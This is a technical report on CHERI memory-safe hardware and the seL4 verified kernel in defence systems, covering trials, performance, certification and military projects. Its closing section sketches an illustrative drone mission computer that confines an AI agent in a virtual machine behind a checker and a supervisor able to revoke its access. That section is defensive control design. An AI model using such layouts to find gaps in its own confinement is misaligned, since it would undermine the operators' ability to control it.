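seL4 and CHERI both use the word "capability", but their capabilities do different jobs. An seL4 capability for a thread lets its holder suspend the thread, and a CHERI capability, which covers a range of memory addresses, cannot express that permission. *Experience of running hybrid CHERI userspace on seL4* (2023) describes an early port to Morello whose developers had planned to explore merging the two kinds but decided that this was the wrong approach. Later work has kept them separate, with seL4 isolating the components and CHERI protecting the code inside them.

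The current version, CHERI-seL4, comes from the CHERI Alliance, an industry group. By April 2025, the group could run seL4's standard tests and benchmarks with every pointer compiled as a capability (CHERI Alliance, 2025). It has also released a version of Microkit, called CHERI-Microkit. *CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit released* describes both as research prototypes that the seL4 Foundation has not endorsed.

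The University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4* reports that programs running directly on seL4 get spatial safety, but not temporal safety or compartments, because nobody has yet written the supporting software. The lack of temporal safety matters less for components that never free memory, as is common in small control software. Guest operating systems in virtual machines can use all of CHERI's features. In a demonstration on Morello, CHERI versions of FreeBSD and Linux ran side by side in separate virtual machines on seL4.

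That arrangement would suit something like the Little Bird's Linux camera software. CHERI would make the software harder to break into, and seL4 would contain an attacker who succeeded. But CHERI-seL4 changes the kernel, so seL4's existing proofs don't apply to it, and nobody has completed new ones. The CHERI Alliance has kept its changes small, partly to make verification easier. For now, a designer has to choose between a verified kernel on an ordinary processor and an unverified kernel that can run CHERI programs.

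## How well has CHERI worked in defence trials and in use?

Defence engineers who tried CHERI moved large programs to it by changing very little code, but they struggled with unstable tools, slower software and a lack of the evidence that safety certification requires. They were using a research prototype, and CHERI has improved since. But in early 2026 most organisations working with CHERI were still evaluating it, building prototypes or running early pilots.

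### DARPA's funding

The University of Cambridge and SRI International, a US research institute, started work on CHERI in 2010 under CRASH, a DARPA programme for designing more secure computers from scratch. DARPA continued the funding through two later programmes, MRC and SSITH. *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board* puts DARPA's support at more than $30 million.

When CRASH ended in 2015, the researchers had an early prototype on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate a new processor. The prototype showed that CHERI could run memory-safe C and C++, but not whether it would fit into a fast commercial processor or work with large amounts of existing software.

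Arm had joined the project in 2014 and worked on these questions with the researchers. Together they compressed capabilities, found ways to protect freed memory, adapted a Unix operating system and proved security properties of the instruction set. Watson and colleagues do not say how much of this came from MRC and how much from SSITH.

### The public attack trial

SSITH began in 2017 and paid several teams to design processors that block common attacks on software. From July to October 2020, DARPA offered cash to security researchers who could defeat these designs. The processors were emulated on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud. Each ran a full set of software, including flawed programs that attackers could have exploited on an ordinary processor.

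DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the trial. They tested more than 980 emulated processors and found ten vulnerabilities, seven rated critical and three high on a standard severity scale. The design teams fixed four during the trial, or three according to DARPA's page about the programme.

DARPA supplied flawed programs, but most of the bug reports did not involve them. It was more productive to have the researchers write a vulnerable program of their own and exploit it in a way that contradicted the processor's security claims, which DARPA had also challenged them to do. Most of the critical vulnerabilities came from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system.

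Security Today's *DARPA's First Bug Bounty Targets Hardware-based Security* (2020) reported that SRI International's design was among the targets. But DARPA's totals cover all the designs together, so they don't show how many of the ten vulnerabilities affected CHERI. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reported that DARPA considered the trial a win. The trial is fairly good evidence that hardware can block common software attacks, but much weaker evidence about CHERI in particular.

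### The UK programme and Morello

In 2019 the UK government launched Digital Security by Design, a programme to move CHERI from the laboratory into industry. The government provided £70 million and expected more than £117 million from companies. The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), written for UKRI, the UK's public research funder, counted £238 million of private co-investment by July 2025. Nearly £132 million of that was related research that companies such as Google and Microsoft paid for outside the programme's own projects. The government later added £13.5 million, according to UKRI's *Digital security by design*.

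The programme's main product was Morello, which Arm released in January 2022. Arm made it by adding CHERI to the Neoverse N1, a processor design that large cloud companies use in their servers. The chip reached its target speed of 2.5 GHz. The researchers had CheriBSD, a CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, running on the first chips within weeks of receiving them.

The programme also paid for two smaller test boards, Sonata and Symphony, and for projects that tried CHERI in particular industries. Thales, a defence and electronics company, led one on a car's braking system.

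UKRI's evaluation considered the programme a success against its original objectives, particularly because of Morello. But the plan for getting CHERI into everyday devices had not worked. Arm was supposed to include CHERI in one of its standard designs, which phone makers would then use. The evaluation called this unlikely in the medium term because updating all the phone software would cost too much unless a major supplier demanded it. It expected CHERI to reach the market first in microcontrollers. In July 2025 no CHERI products were in use, so the programme had not yet reduced cyber attacks.

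### How the Dstl study worked

The most detailed evidence about CHERI in defence comes from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the UK Ministry of Defence. Dstl gave Morello boards and up to 12 months of funding to 15 teams from industry and universities. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes what the teams found.

Each team chose software that was or could be used in defence and ported it, adapting it to run on the new hardware. Three teams worked on drone software, including flight control components. Another ported a cross-domain system, which controls the movement of data between networks with different security levels. Others chose a smart camera, a vehicle monitoring system, components for autonomous systems and an operating-system kernel. Eleven of the 15 teams used CheriBSD.

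Faily thought defence was a good test of CHERI because so much of its software is in C or C++ and stays in service for decades. Rewriting all of it in a safer language is often impractical, so recompiling it for a safer processor would be much more attractive, if that worked.

The software varied too much to compare fairly by numbers, so Faily asked each team for a written report on its aims, difficulties and conclusions. Faily analysed the reports using grounded theory, which builds an explanation from what people report instead of testing a theory chosen in advance. Faily labelled passages by theme, then merged and compared the themes. No new themes emerged after the twelfth report, and the final analysis had 88 themes, based on 321 quotations.

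This method is good for finding the problems engineers encounter, but it doesn't show how common each problem would be elsewhere. One person did all the labelling, and commercial restrictions kept the teams' own words out of the paper, so readers can't check how Faily interpreted them. The teams mostly tested whether their software still worked, apart from a few improvised tests of memory protection. The study therefore gives much better evidence of how hard CHERI is to adopt than of how well it stops attacks.

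### The six blockers and the reply

Faily identified six kinds of blocker, problems that slowed the teams down and often forced them to scale back their plans. Lindsay and Shaw replied in *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, which the CHERI Alliance published on its website. Both work for Codasip, which sells CHERI processor designs.

| Blocker | What the teams encountered | Lindsay and Shaw's reply |
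|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Other software they relied on had not been ported to CheriBSD | The Alliance now hosts a growing collection of CHERI software |
| Scarce knowledge | Outdated and scattered documentation, especially about compartments | The Alliance needs to produce more training material and examples |
| Missing tools | Familiar programming tools did not work, and some debuggers could not connect a crash in a compartment to the source code | Compilers have improved, and established defence suppliers have invested in CHERI tools |
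| Performance | Slower software, with up to 35% less throughput in one case | Recent benchmarks show an average cost of 3.8% |
| Unstable platform | Processor resets, unpredictable startup times and operating-system crashes | Morello was a research chip, with less testing than a commercial one |
| Technical debt | Old code that made assumptions about the size of pointers or could not handle CHERI's exceptions | Recompiling for memory safety is much easier than redesigning a program to use compartments |

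Lindsay and Shaw make a good case about the hardware. Arm had little time and money for Morello and had to fit CHERI into an existing processor. For example, it left the connections to memory narrower than a capability and did not extend the processor's branch predictor to predict bounds. A processor designed for CHERI from the start should avoid these problems.

Their answer is weaker on documentation and tools, where they mostly agree with Faily and describe what the Alliance plans to do. These problems may matter more to a defence contractor than the chip's speed. Faily warns that engineers who can't find reliable guidance may copy insecure code from the internet.

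### How much code the teams had to change

To port a library of 216,650 lines, one team had to add ten lines to set up the compiler and change another 39 to build the library and its examples, or about one line in every 4,400.

This is a very small change, but as Faily points out, the number of lines doesn't show how long it took to find them. The same team also found a problem of the kind that can take much longer to diagnose than to fix. CMake, a widely used build tool, used pointer size to decide whether a computer was 32-bit or 64-bit. Morello is a 64-bit processor with 128-bit pointers, so CMake could not identify it correctly.

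Software that does unusual things with memory is harder to port. *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (2026) describes moving the Ruby interpreter to CHERI, which required workarounds that themselves reduced performance. Faily also expected software closer to the hardware, such as device drivers and kernels, to need more work.

The study's three enablers, or features of CHERI that helped the teams, were the low number of changes, good tools for finding memory errors, and better code at the end of the project. CHERI's compiler and debugger caught errors that other tools had missed, and the teams fixed them.

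One team suggested testing software on Morello even if the final product would run on an ordinary processor. A defence contractor could do this without waiting for a certified CHERI chip. The finished product would have fewer memory errors, although CHERI would not protect it from any that remained.

### New risks

Faily also found five ways in which CHERI could make a system less secure if engineers used it badly:

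- **State leaks:** Data can leak into a compartment through objects that it shares with other parts of the program.
- **Memory leaks:** A program that manages its compartments badly may fail to release memory it no longer needs.
- **Use after free:** A program may keep a valid capability for memory that it has already freed.
- **Unsafe defaults:** The compiler's standard settings sacrifice some protection to stay compatible with older code.
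- **Unstable tools:** Engineers may make insecure changes just to keep a program running. One team got an error and couldn't tell whether it was a bug or a security feature.

Faily's section on use after free is partly out of date. Faily wrote that there were no plans to add temporal safety to CHERI, but Lindsay and Shaw point out that CheriBSD now provides it for ordinary programs. They do not address Faily's concern that using it would probably break compatibility with some existing software.

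Faily recommended removing the unsafe defaults, even though this would make porting harder. That seems right for a military platform, where discovering after delivery that some protection was never switched on would be much worse than the extra porting work.

The crashes that CHERI causes when it blocks a memory error can also be a safety hazard. One team worried that unusual operating conditions could make a program try to access memory outside its compartment, triggering an exception that nobody had planned for.

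### Certification

Developers normally have to provide evidence that they built new software properly before an aircraft can use it. The main standard for this in civil aviation is DO-178C, which Faily uses as an example. It requires documents such as requirements, designs and test plans.

Much of the software for CHERI is open source and lacks the documents needed as evidence under DO-178C. Faily describes this lack as prohibitive. Assessors would also find it hard to approve the hardware, because the board sometimes reset itself or behaved in ways that nobody could explain.

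Lindsay and Shaw reply that a finished RISC-V standard for CHERI will give these industries a stable basis for development. They add that nobody has to use open-source software, because AdaCore and Wind River, two established suppliers to defence and aerospace, have invested in CHERI versions of their tools and operating systems. Commercial suppliers could well produce the missing documents. A standard would also help, but it specifies only what a processor should do, so assessors would still need evidence that a particular chip meets it.

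A year after Dstl's paper, the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) still listed gaps in certification among the main barriers to using CHERI.

### How much CHERI slows software down

The 35% loss of throughput that Faily reports occurred only at times, in one popular open-source framework for sending requests between programs over a network. Faily could not tell whether the cause was CHERI, Morello's design or mistakes in porting. Engineers may therefore encounter losses this large, but the figure is a poor estimate of how much CHERI itself reduces throughput. Lindsay and Shaw's 3.8% is also hard to interpret, because they do not say which programs or processor it applies to.

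Other researchers have made more controlled measurements. *Secure Rewind and Discard on ARM Morello* (2024) tested a web server, and *Mon CHÉRI* (2024) tested CHERI with an added check that stops programs from reading memory before writing to it. *CHERI-D* (2026) compared three ways of protecting freed memory.

| What the researchers measured | Hardware | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx web server with every pointer a capability | Morello | 0.78% less throughput | *Secure Rewind and Discard on ARM Morello* |
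| CoreMark, a small processor benchmark, with CHERI and the extra check | FPGA | 7% | *Mon CHÉRI* |
| Freed-memory protection with Cornucopia Reloaded, the method on which CheriBSD's is based | FPGA | 13.3% on average | *CHERI-D* |
| Freed-memory protection with PICASSO's coloured capabilities | FPGA | 5.8% on average | *CHERI-D* |
| Freed-memory protection with CHERI-D's own method | FPGA | 1.6% on average | *CHERI-D* |

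The last three rows cover only the protection of freed memory, using parts of the standard SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks. *PICASSO* had earlier reported similar results, 11% for the existing method and 5% for its own.

Individual programs can differ greatly from the average. One of the benchmarks, a network simulator that allocates memory very often, took about twice as long with the existing method. The newer methods do not help every program. With SQLite, a small database, CHERI-D reduced the average overhead only from 7% to 6%, and the slowest operations still took about a third longer. Control software that never frees memory would avoid this overhead altogether.

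CHERI's other main drawback is the size of its pointers. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found that doubling their size halves the amount of pointer-heavy data that fits in a cache, so the processor fetches data from slower memory more often. Copying a block of ordinary data was no slower than usual.

This suggests that CHERI should slow image processing less than it slows a database, because images are mostly large blocks of numbers with few pointers. But some of Dstl's teams reported slower machine learning. Faily does not give a figure or a definite cause, so anyone planning to run an AI model on a CHERI processor would need to measure the effect on their own system.

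### How many vulnerabilities CHERI would stop

Watson and colleagues cite two estimates of the share of past vulnerabilities that CHERI would have stopped. Microsoft's security team estimated at least 67% for Microsoft's own products, and Capabilities Limited, a company that supports CHERI research, estimated 74% for open-source desktop software. Both estimates are based on past records, not on attacks against working CHERI systems.

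UKRI's evaluation says that memory-safety errors account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, and that CHERI can stop 70% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities. If both figures are right, CHERI would stop about half of all reported vulnerabilities, because 70% of 70% is 49%. Descriptions of CHERI that mention only "70%" can therefore make it sound more effective than it is.

Faily was more sceptical and found that CHERI stops only two of the ten most dangerous types of software weakness by default. It might also stop a third, use after free. Some of the others have nothing to do with memory, such as failing to check a user's permissions.

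Lindsay and Shaw accept this count, but argue that attackers exploit the weaknesses CHERI stops more than any others. Writing outside the bounds of a buffer topped a 2024 list of weaknesses that attackers had exploited.

These positions are compatible. CHERI blocks some of attackers' most useful techniques, but it can't prevent attacks that exploit errors in a program's logic. For a military platform, which vulnerabilities remain also matters more than the share that CHERI stops. Stopping 70% of vulnerabilities does not necessarily stop 70% of attacks, because an attacker may need only one way in.

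### Operating-system flaws and compartments

CHERI's memory protection has held up better than its compartments on large operating systems. In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) found that the CHERI versions of FreeBSD and Linux were protected against memory corruption, but that flaws in both operating systems could let malicious code escape its compartment. They also proposed ways to prevent such escapes.

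The finding does not contradict the proofs about Morello, which cover the processor's instructions but not the operating systems that run on it. In DARPA's trial six years earlier, most of the critical vulnerabilities also involved the connection between hardware and software.

Compartments inside a Linux or FreeBSD program are therefore better as an extra layer of defence than as the only barrier around untrusted code. A few of the flaws may be easy to fix, but both operating systems are large and probably contain others. A designer would still want a stronger boundary, such as separate virtual machines on seL4, between a drone's camera software and its flight controls. Some of Dstl's teams also considered virtual machines easier to use than CHERI compartments.

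The analysis does not cover CHERIoT, which has its own operating system and much less code to trust, so the results may not apply to CHERIoT's compartments.

### The first commercial chips

CHERIoT was also the first version of CHERI to reach a commercial microcontroller. SCI Semiconductor, a British company founded in 2022, makes the microcontroller, which is called ICENI. CHERIoT (2025) announced in November that the first chips were on their way back from the factory and that mass production would start in 2026. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), by one of SCI's founders, showed a working chip the following March. The chip runs at up to 250 MHz and includes CHERIoT's protection for freed memory.

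By September 2026 SCI had orders worth more than £2 million, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) reports another £7.7 million in government contracts and demand that exceeded the company's manufacturing capacity. SCI designs and packages the chips in the UK, but a factory in Germany makes them. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing its ICENI range.

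A microcontroller of this kind could not replace the mission computer on a helicopter such as the Little Bird, because that computer had to run Linux. Replacing it would require a larger processor, such as Codasip's X730.

The X730 is a 64-bit processor design that Codasip first demonstrated in 2023. Codasip licenses its designs to other companies, which have to manufacture the chips. RISC-V International's *Codasip platform accelerates CHERI adoption* (2025) describes a development kit that lets engineers write software for the X730 before any chip exists. Codasip's chief executive, Ron Black, said in the CHERI Alliance interview *Why Codasip went all‑in on CHERI* that the company would also start selling chips and FPGAs because several customers, especially in defence and critical infrastructure, had asked for physical products.

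Codasip is now relying on CHERI for its future. Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip's low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026) reports that Codasip has sold its simpler processor designs to Onsemi, a large chip maker, and no longer focuses on products without CHERI. Codasip had earlier considered selling the whole company.

Both suppliers are small, which is a risk for military buyers who expect to maintain equipment for decades. Open designs reduce the risk somewhat. If SCI closed, for instance, another company could make a chip from the open-source CHERIoT-Ibex processor, though a military customer would probably have to repeat certification for the new chip.

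### The unfinished RISC-V standard

A common standard would also make buyers less dependent on one supplier, because the same software could run on different companies' processors. RISC-V International has been working on a standard, but it is late. Its *CHERI Ratification Plan* set August 2025 for final approval, but *CHERI is being standardised* (Moore, 2026) still described the process as under way in March 2026.

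The May 2026 draft was at the stage RISC-V International calls "stable", meaning that it expected few changes but ruled none out. That month, developers added the first support for the draft to the main version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026) covers most of the basic instructions. Engineers had previously needed a separate version of the compiler, so this should eventually solve some of the tool problems that Dstl's teams had.

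Parts of the draft that matter for military systems are less advanced. RISC-V International still listed support for virtual machines, and the instructions that let a program seal one capability using another, as experimental and not ready for approval. A drone designer who wanted to run Linux in a virtual machine on a CHERI processor would therefore depend on features that could still change.

### Adoption in defence

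Governments still fund much of the work on CHERI. The CHERI Research Centre, which opened at Cambridge in 2025, reports that the UK announced another £21 million that November to help move CHERI into products. *Recent updates on CHERI and the CHERI Research Centre (CRC)* (Watson, 2025) lists DARPA among the centre's funders, alongside Arm, Google and Codasip.

Black expects defence to be the first industry to adopt CHERI commercially. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Alliance's assessment also names defence as a promising market. It found that software was developing quickly while hardware lagged, and that most organisations were still using FPGAs, prototypes or early microcontrollers. CHERI does not yet appear to have had a public test on a military vehicle comparable to the Little Bird's flights.

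Part of the difficulty is that software companies want evidence that CHERI is worth the effort, while chip makers want evidence that customers will buy it. Faily notes that neither can easily get this evidence first. A defence ministry could help by paying for trials on real equipment or by requiring memory safety in its contracts. UKRI's evaluation recommended that the UK government include CHERI in its procurement rules as one way to meet security standards.

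Such rules would need to define memory safety clearly, or suppliers could meet them with much weaker protection. The CHERI Research Centre is helping ETSI, a European standards organisation, to write such definitions and levels of assurance. These would also apply to other approaches, including programming languages such as Rust, so CHERI would still have to compete on cost and ease of use.

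## Where has seL4 been used in military systems since HACMS?

Some governments now use seL4 in security equipment but have said little publicly about what that equipment is. The military projects with published details are demonstrations, laboratory tests and funded prototypes, and none is known to have reached regular service.

| Project | Platform | Furthest stage made public |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Equipment that keeps parts of a computer system separate | In use |
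| HACMS Ground Team | Army transport truck and small robot | Demonstrated in 2017 |
| CASE | Avionics of the CH-47F helicopter | Laboratory demonstration in 2021 |
| PROVERS | Autonomy software for small drones | Simulated flight on real computer hardware in 2025 |
| Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software | Satellites | Simulated satellite in 2023, still in development in 2026 |
| ARSENAL | Army ground vehicles | Two proofs of concept by 2026 |
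| Throwbot 3 | Throwable reconnaissance robot | Demonstration scheduled for September 2026 |

### Products in service

The first defence products containing seL4 appeared in about 2018, according to *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022), and "national security systems" now use the kernel, according to Heiser's March 2026 article *seL4*. Neither source names the products or systems. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* says that many products have not been or cannot be made public. It classes the Little Bird and the DEF CON quadcopter as "tech demos". The products it names are mostly development tools and civilian equipment, such as a voice system for air traffic controllers.

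The best evidence of government use comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC began studying seL4 in 2016. When it joined the seL4 Foundation, it said that many government systems had previously needed custom hardware to keep their parts separate, and that seL4 could now do this in software. ADS's *NCSC joins the seL4 Foundation* reports that the NCSC was already using seL4 this way in several high-assurance settings and had saved money. Such equipment probably protects sensitive information rather than steering vehicles.

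In 2022 the NCSC was also working with defence companies to deploy seL4, according to SoS-VO's *Project Will Make sel4 Cyber Security Technology Usable*. UNSW (2022) announced that the NCSC had agreed that year to fund Heiser's research group. The programme for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit listed a talk by an NCSC engineer on ten years of this work, including several products and systems built on seL4.

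Trustworthy Systems' *Real-world engagement* describes a similar Australian device, the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, developed with the defence department's research group. The device shows information from networks with different classifications on one screen without letting data pass between them. Trustworthy Systems presents it as a solution to a real problem but does not claim that the armed forces have put it into service.

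### Convoy trucks and satellites

DARPA says that since the Little Bird tests it has successfully applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It gives no details of either project and does not say whether they used seL4.

The trucks DARPA mentions may be from HACMS itself rather than a later use of seL4. Trustworthy Systems reports that the Ground Team put seL4-based software on a small robot and on a Heavy Equipment Transporter, an army truck fitted with a self-driving kit. The team wanted people who weren't verification experts to be able to combine trusted and untrusted software on one vehicle. It showed the results at the final HACMS demonstration in April 2017.

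Rockwell Collins, which led the HACMS Air Team, also won a contract to apply the technology to US Navy programmes. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* mentions an earlier demonstration on a soldier's vision helmet. The contract shows Navy interest but does not establish that any ship or aircraft received the software.

### CASE

HACMS had depended on researchers who knew the tools well. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to make the approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental" (Cofer 2022, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*). Cofer led the work at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins.

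The team's tools, called BriefCASE, start from a model of the system in AADL, the design language used in HACMS. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, describe the process:

1. Analysis tools search the model for weaknesses and suggest security requirements.
2. The engineer picks a standard remedy for each one, such as a filter that blocks badly formed messages or a virtual machine for old software.
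3. The tools add the remedy to the model. For filters and monitors, they also generate the code and a proof that it meets its specification.
4. The tools generate the seL4 configuration and check that it allows every flow of information in the model and no others.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of HACMS, where people had to argue informally that the finished system matched its design.

The team first tried BriefCASE on a surveillance drone whose route-planning software ran on Linux. The tools put the planner in a virtual machine. A filter then checked that each flight plan was well formed, and a monitor raised an alert if the plan entered a forbidden area. The drone also refused commands from a ground station until the station supplied evidence that nobody had altered its software. This check goes further than HACMS, which trusted any station with the right keys, but it would not detect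 a malicious operator using unaltered software.

The drone's seL4 kernel ran a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor. seL4 still has no finished integrity proof for that setup, although Cofer and colleagues call the drone's kernel "fully verified".

The final demonstration, in December 2021, took place in a laboratory and used the avionics of the CH-47F Chinook transport helicopter. Collins engineers added wireless tablets to show pilots and soldiers nearby air traffic. They turned an existing video processor into a gateway running seL4, so everything from the tablets had to pass through its checks. In the demonstration, the system blocked a tablet running malicious code and marked false aircraft that an attacker had added to the traffic data.

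Most of the engineers had never used formal methods, but they finished on time and within budget. They needed the researchers' help to write specifications and had underestimated how much processing time the monitors would take. Nobody had updated seL4's proofs for the processor in the helicopter equipment, although Cofer and colleagues expected only minor differences. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that ordinary engineers can use the tools than that the resulting system was secure.

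### PROVERS

PROVERS, which began in 2024, aims to fit verification into the way defence companies already write software, so that their own developers can maintain the proofs as the code changes. According to Cofer's *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (2024), the Collins team intends to use its results in the US Army's Launched Effects. These are small drones launched from a tube, alone or in teams, for missions that can include lethal attacks.

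The software for this is RapidEdge, which Collins designed to control several drones with little human involvement. An operator sets a goal and some preferences, and the software divides up the work and steers each aircraft. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the team ran RapidEdge unchanged on seL4. In a simulated surveillance mission, the drones behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

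The team simplified the test because RapidEdge needs several processor cores and seL4's support for them was unfinished. They ran one part of RapidEdge on seL4 and left two of its applications on the simulator.

The part running on seL4 was in a single Linux virtual machine, like the Little Bird's software after the first step of its retrofit, so seL4 did not isolate that part's components from each other. Cofer planned to add a firewall, a guard on network traffic and a monitor for unusual behaviour. Until the team adds these, seL4 can limit which devices and networks the autonomy software reaches, but not what the software sends to the autopilot.

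### Satellites

The Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory are developing Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software (CHSS). According to *Holding the High Ground* (Skowyra, Mergendahl and Khazan, 2023), the project assumes that an attacker has already compromised part of the software, perhaps through a supplier, and that no human can respond in time. It also assumes that any defence that endangers the satellite is worse than the attack, and that some of the software will always be impossible to modify.

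CHSS uses Magnetite, an operating system written in the memory-safe language Rust on top of seL4. Each part of the flight software can communicate only through a channel that checks messages against a security policy. If a part breaks the policy or stops reporting that it is healthy, the system restarts it. If that fails, the system restarts all the flight software and then the whole computer. As a last resort, it loads a much simpler program that shares no code with the original and keeps the satellite safe until engineers on the ground send a repair. seL4 has no such recovery process, and a satellite needs one because nobody can physically reach it.

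The researchers moved the control software from an existing Space Force mission to CHSS and ran it on a real flight computer connected to simulated sensors and motors. On CHSS, the software controlled the simulated satellite safely and ran about as fast as on a version of Linux that satellites already use. The test measured control and timing, so it provides little evidence of how well CHSS would resist a skilled attacker.

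Older satellite software is the main remaining problem. In 2026 DornerWorks, an engineering company that specialises in seL4, was adding a way to run this software in a virtual machine on CHSS. Engineers could then move applications out of the virtual machine one at a time and have a working satellite at every stage.

### Army vehicles and a throwable robot

ARSENAL, a project by the company Trusted Science and Technology, is moving the US Army's library of driving and navigation software to seL4. The library is for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of software that many military ground robots use and that normally runs on Linux. An attacker who exploits a flaw in Linux could crash a vehicle that uses the library.

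By the 2026 summit, the developers had two proofs of concept. Both run a newer version of ROS, one on a reduced copy of Linux on top of seL4 and the other directly on seL4, which requires much more rewriting. They planned to keep essential functions such as remote driving and drop others, such as visual displays. They still had to finish the integration, add the security functions and demonstrate the result.

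DornerWorks has also put seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small robot that soldiers and police throw into a building to look around. The seL4 Foundation (2026) scheduled a demonstration for its September summit in Vancouver. An enemy could pick up a robot this light and take it apart, so the project aims to protect its data as well as its controls. seL4 can help defend against attacks through the robot's software, but it cannot stop someone from reading an unencrypted memory chip.

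### Old software, drivers and skills

As on the Little Bird, engineers can put old software into one virtual machine fairly quickly, but to divide it further they have to find out what each part depends on and often rewrite it. Skowyra and colleagues add that satellite builders prefer code that has already flown in space and that some suppliers provide only the compiled program.

Device drivers are another obstacle, because seL4 comes with none. Heiser's group is building LionsOS, an open-source operating system for seL4, and keeps its drivers simple. One LionsOS network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device. Rewriting every driver would still be impractical, so LionsOS can also run a Linux driver in its own virtual machine. Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices, because a reused driver depends on all of Linux.

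Verifying a driver also requires an accurate description of the device. Galois, which worked on HACMS, verified an existing network driver for a system already in use, basing its model of the device on the manufacturer's datasheet. Researchers at UNSW, where Heiser works, warn that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so a verified driver could still fail on the real device.

Few engineers know how to design a good system on seL4. Heiser wrote in a 2026 article that most successful deployments involved either seL4's creators or companies that had hired several UNSW graduates. In a 2024 talk, Cofer compared defence contractors with large technology companies, which can pay for rare skills and choose their own tools. Contractors have trouble recruiting, and the available verification tools are fragile and do not fit their established processes.

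Heiser believes that LionsOS and a commercial system, Kry10 OS, have now solved the usability problem. This seems premature for defence. *Compositional Reasoning for Defense and Aerospace Systems* (Cofer, July 2026) still described barriers to the adoption of formal methods by defence and aerospace companies, even though large technology companies were using them successfully.

### Certification and standards

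For military aircraft, the relevant standards include DO-178C and MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness handbook. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, which Cofer helped to write, so the rules allow proofs as evidence, but they don't require them. A proof about seL4 also doesn't show that the drivers or mission software work correctly. A contractor could therefore pay for verification and still have to do most of the usual testing. None of the projects described here has reported an airworthiness approval that relied on seL4's proofs.

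A panel at the 2026 summit, which included Cofer and a scientist from Dstl, was due to discuss why this is hard to change. Companies do not invest in verification tools without a market, and the market stays small unless regulators require verification. Regulators are reluctant to require it while the tools are immature and few people are qualified. CHERI's suppliers face a similar problem.

An Air Force trial could provide some of the missing evidence. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced a roughly two-year project to use formal methods on the software of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months. DARPA hopes to find more problems earlier and to generate some of the airworthiness evidence automatically. DARPA does not say there that the Reaper will use seL4, but a good result would make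 it easier to argue that proofs should replace some tests.

Standards in Europe are changing sooner. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with it. The draft standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, originally did not mention formal verification. Developers of a verified kernel would have gained no advantage from its proofs and would still have needed weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors.

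June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation and Proofcraft, proposed three additions to the standard. They list formal verification as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, the same properties that researchers have proved for some versions of seL4. The committee had accepted all three by the 2026 summit, although the standard was not yet final. Proofcraft sells verification services, so it stands to benefit from these additions.

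The act does not apply to products made exclusively for defence or national security, so the standard will not change how armed forces certify a drone. It could still help them indirectly, because if more commercial companies pay for verified operating systems, defence contractors should have better tools and more trained engineers to draw on.

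## How could an AI agent be confined with seL4 and CHERI?

On a drone, seL4 could confine an AI agent to a virtual machine where it can receive the camera's video and suggest places to fly, but can't contact the flight computer. CHERI could separate the parts of the agent's software, so that a flaw in one part exposes less of the rest. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a case of an AI agent running on seL4 or on a CHERI processor. The design in this section is therefore an illustration, based on the published layout of the HACMS mission computers.

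### A mission computer with an agent on board

The agent runs on Linux in its own virtual machine, much as the camera software did on the HACMS helicopter. Most of the other components run directly on seL4.

| Component | Software | What its capabilities let it do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AI model and tools, on Linux in a virtual machine | Read the video buffer, send proposed waypoints to the checker and receive one answer to each |
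| Camera | Driver on Linux, in a second virtual machine | Control the camera and write to the video buffer |
| Checker | Small native component | Receive proposals, read the aircraft's position and send accepted waypoints to the mission manager |
| Mission manager | Native | Keep the route, publish the position and exchange messages with the flight-link driver |
| Flight-link driver | Native | Control the network hardware that leads to the flight computer |
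| Encryption | Native | Use the keys, exchange messages with the radio driver and pass on the operator's orders |
| Radio driver | Native | Control the radio and exchange encrypted messages with the encryption component |
| Supervisor | Native | Revoke the agent's capability for the checker, or stop its virtual machine |
| Weapon controller | Native | Release a weapon on an order from the encryption component |

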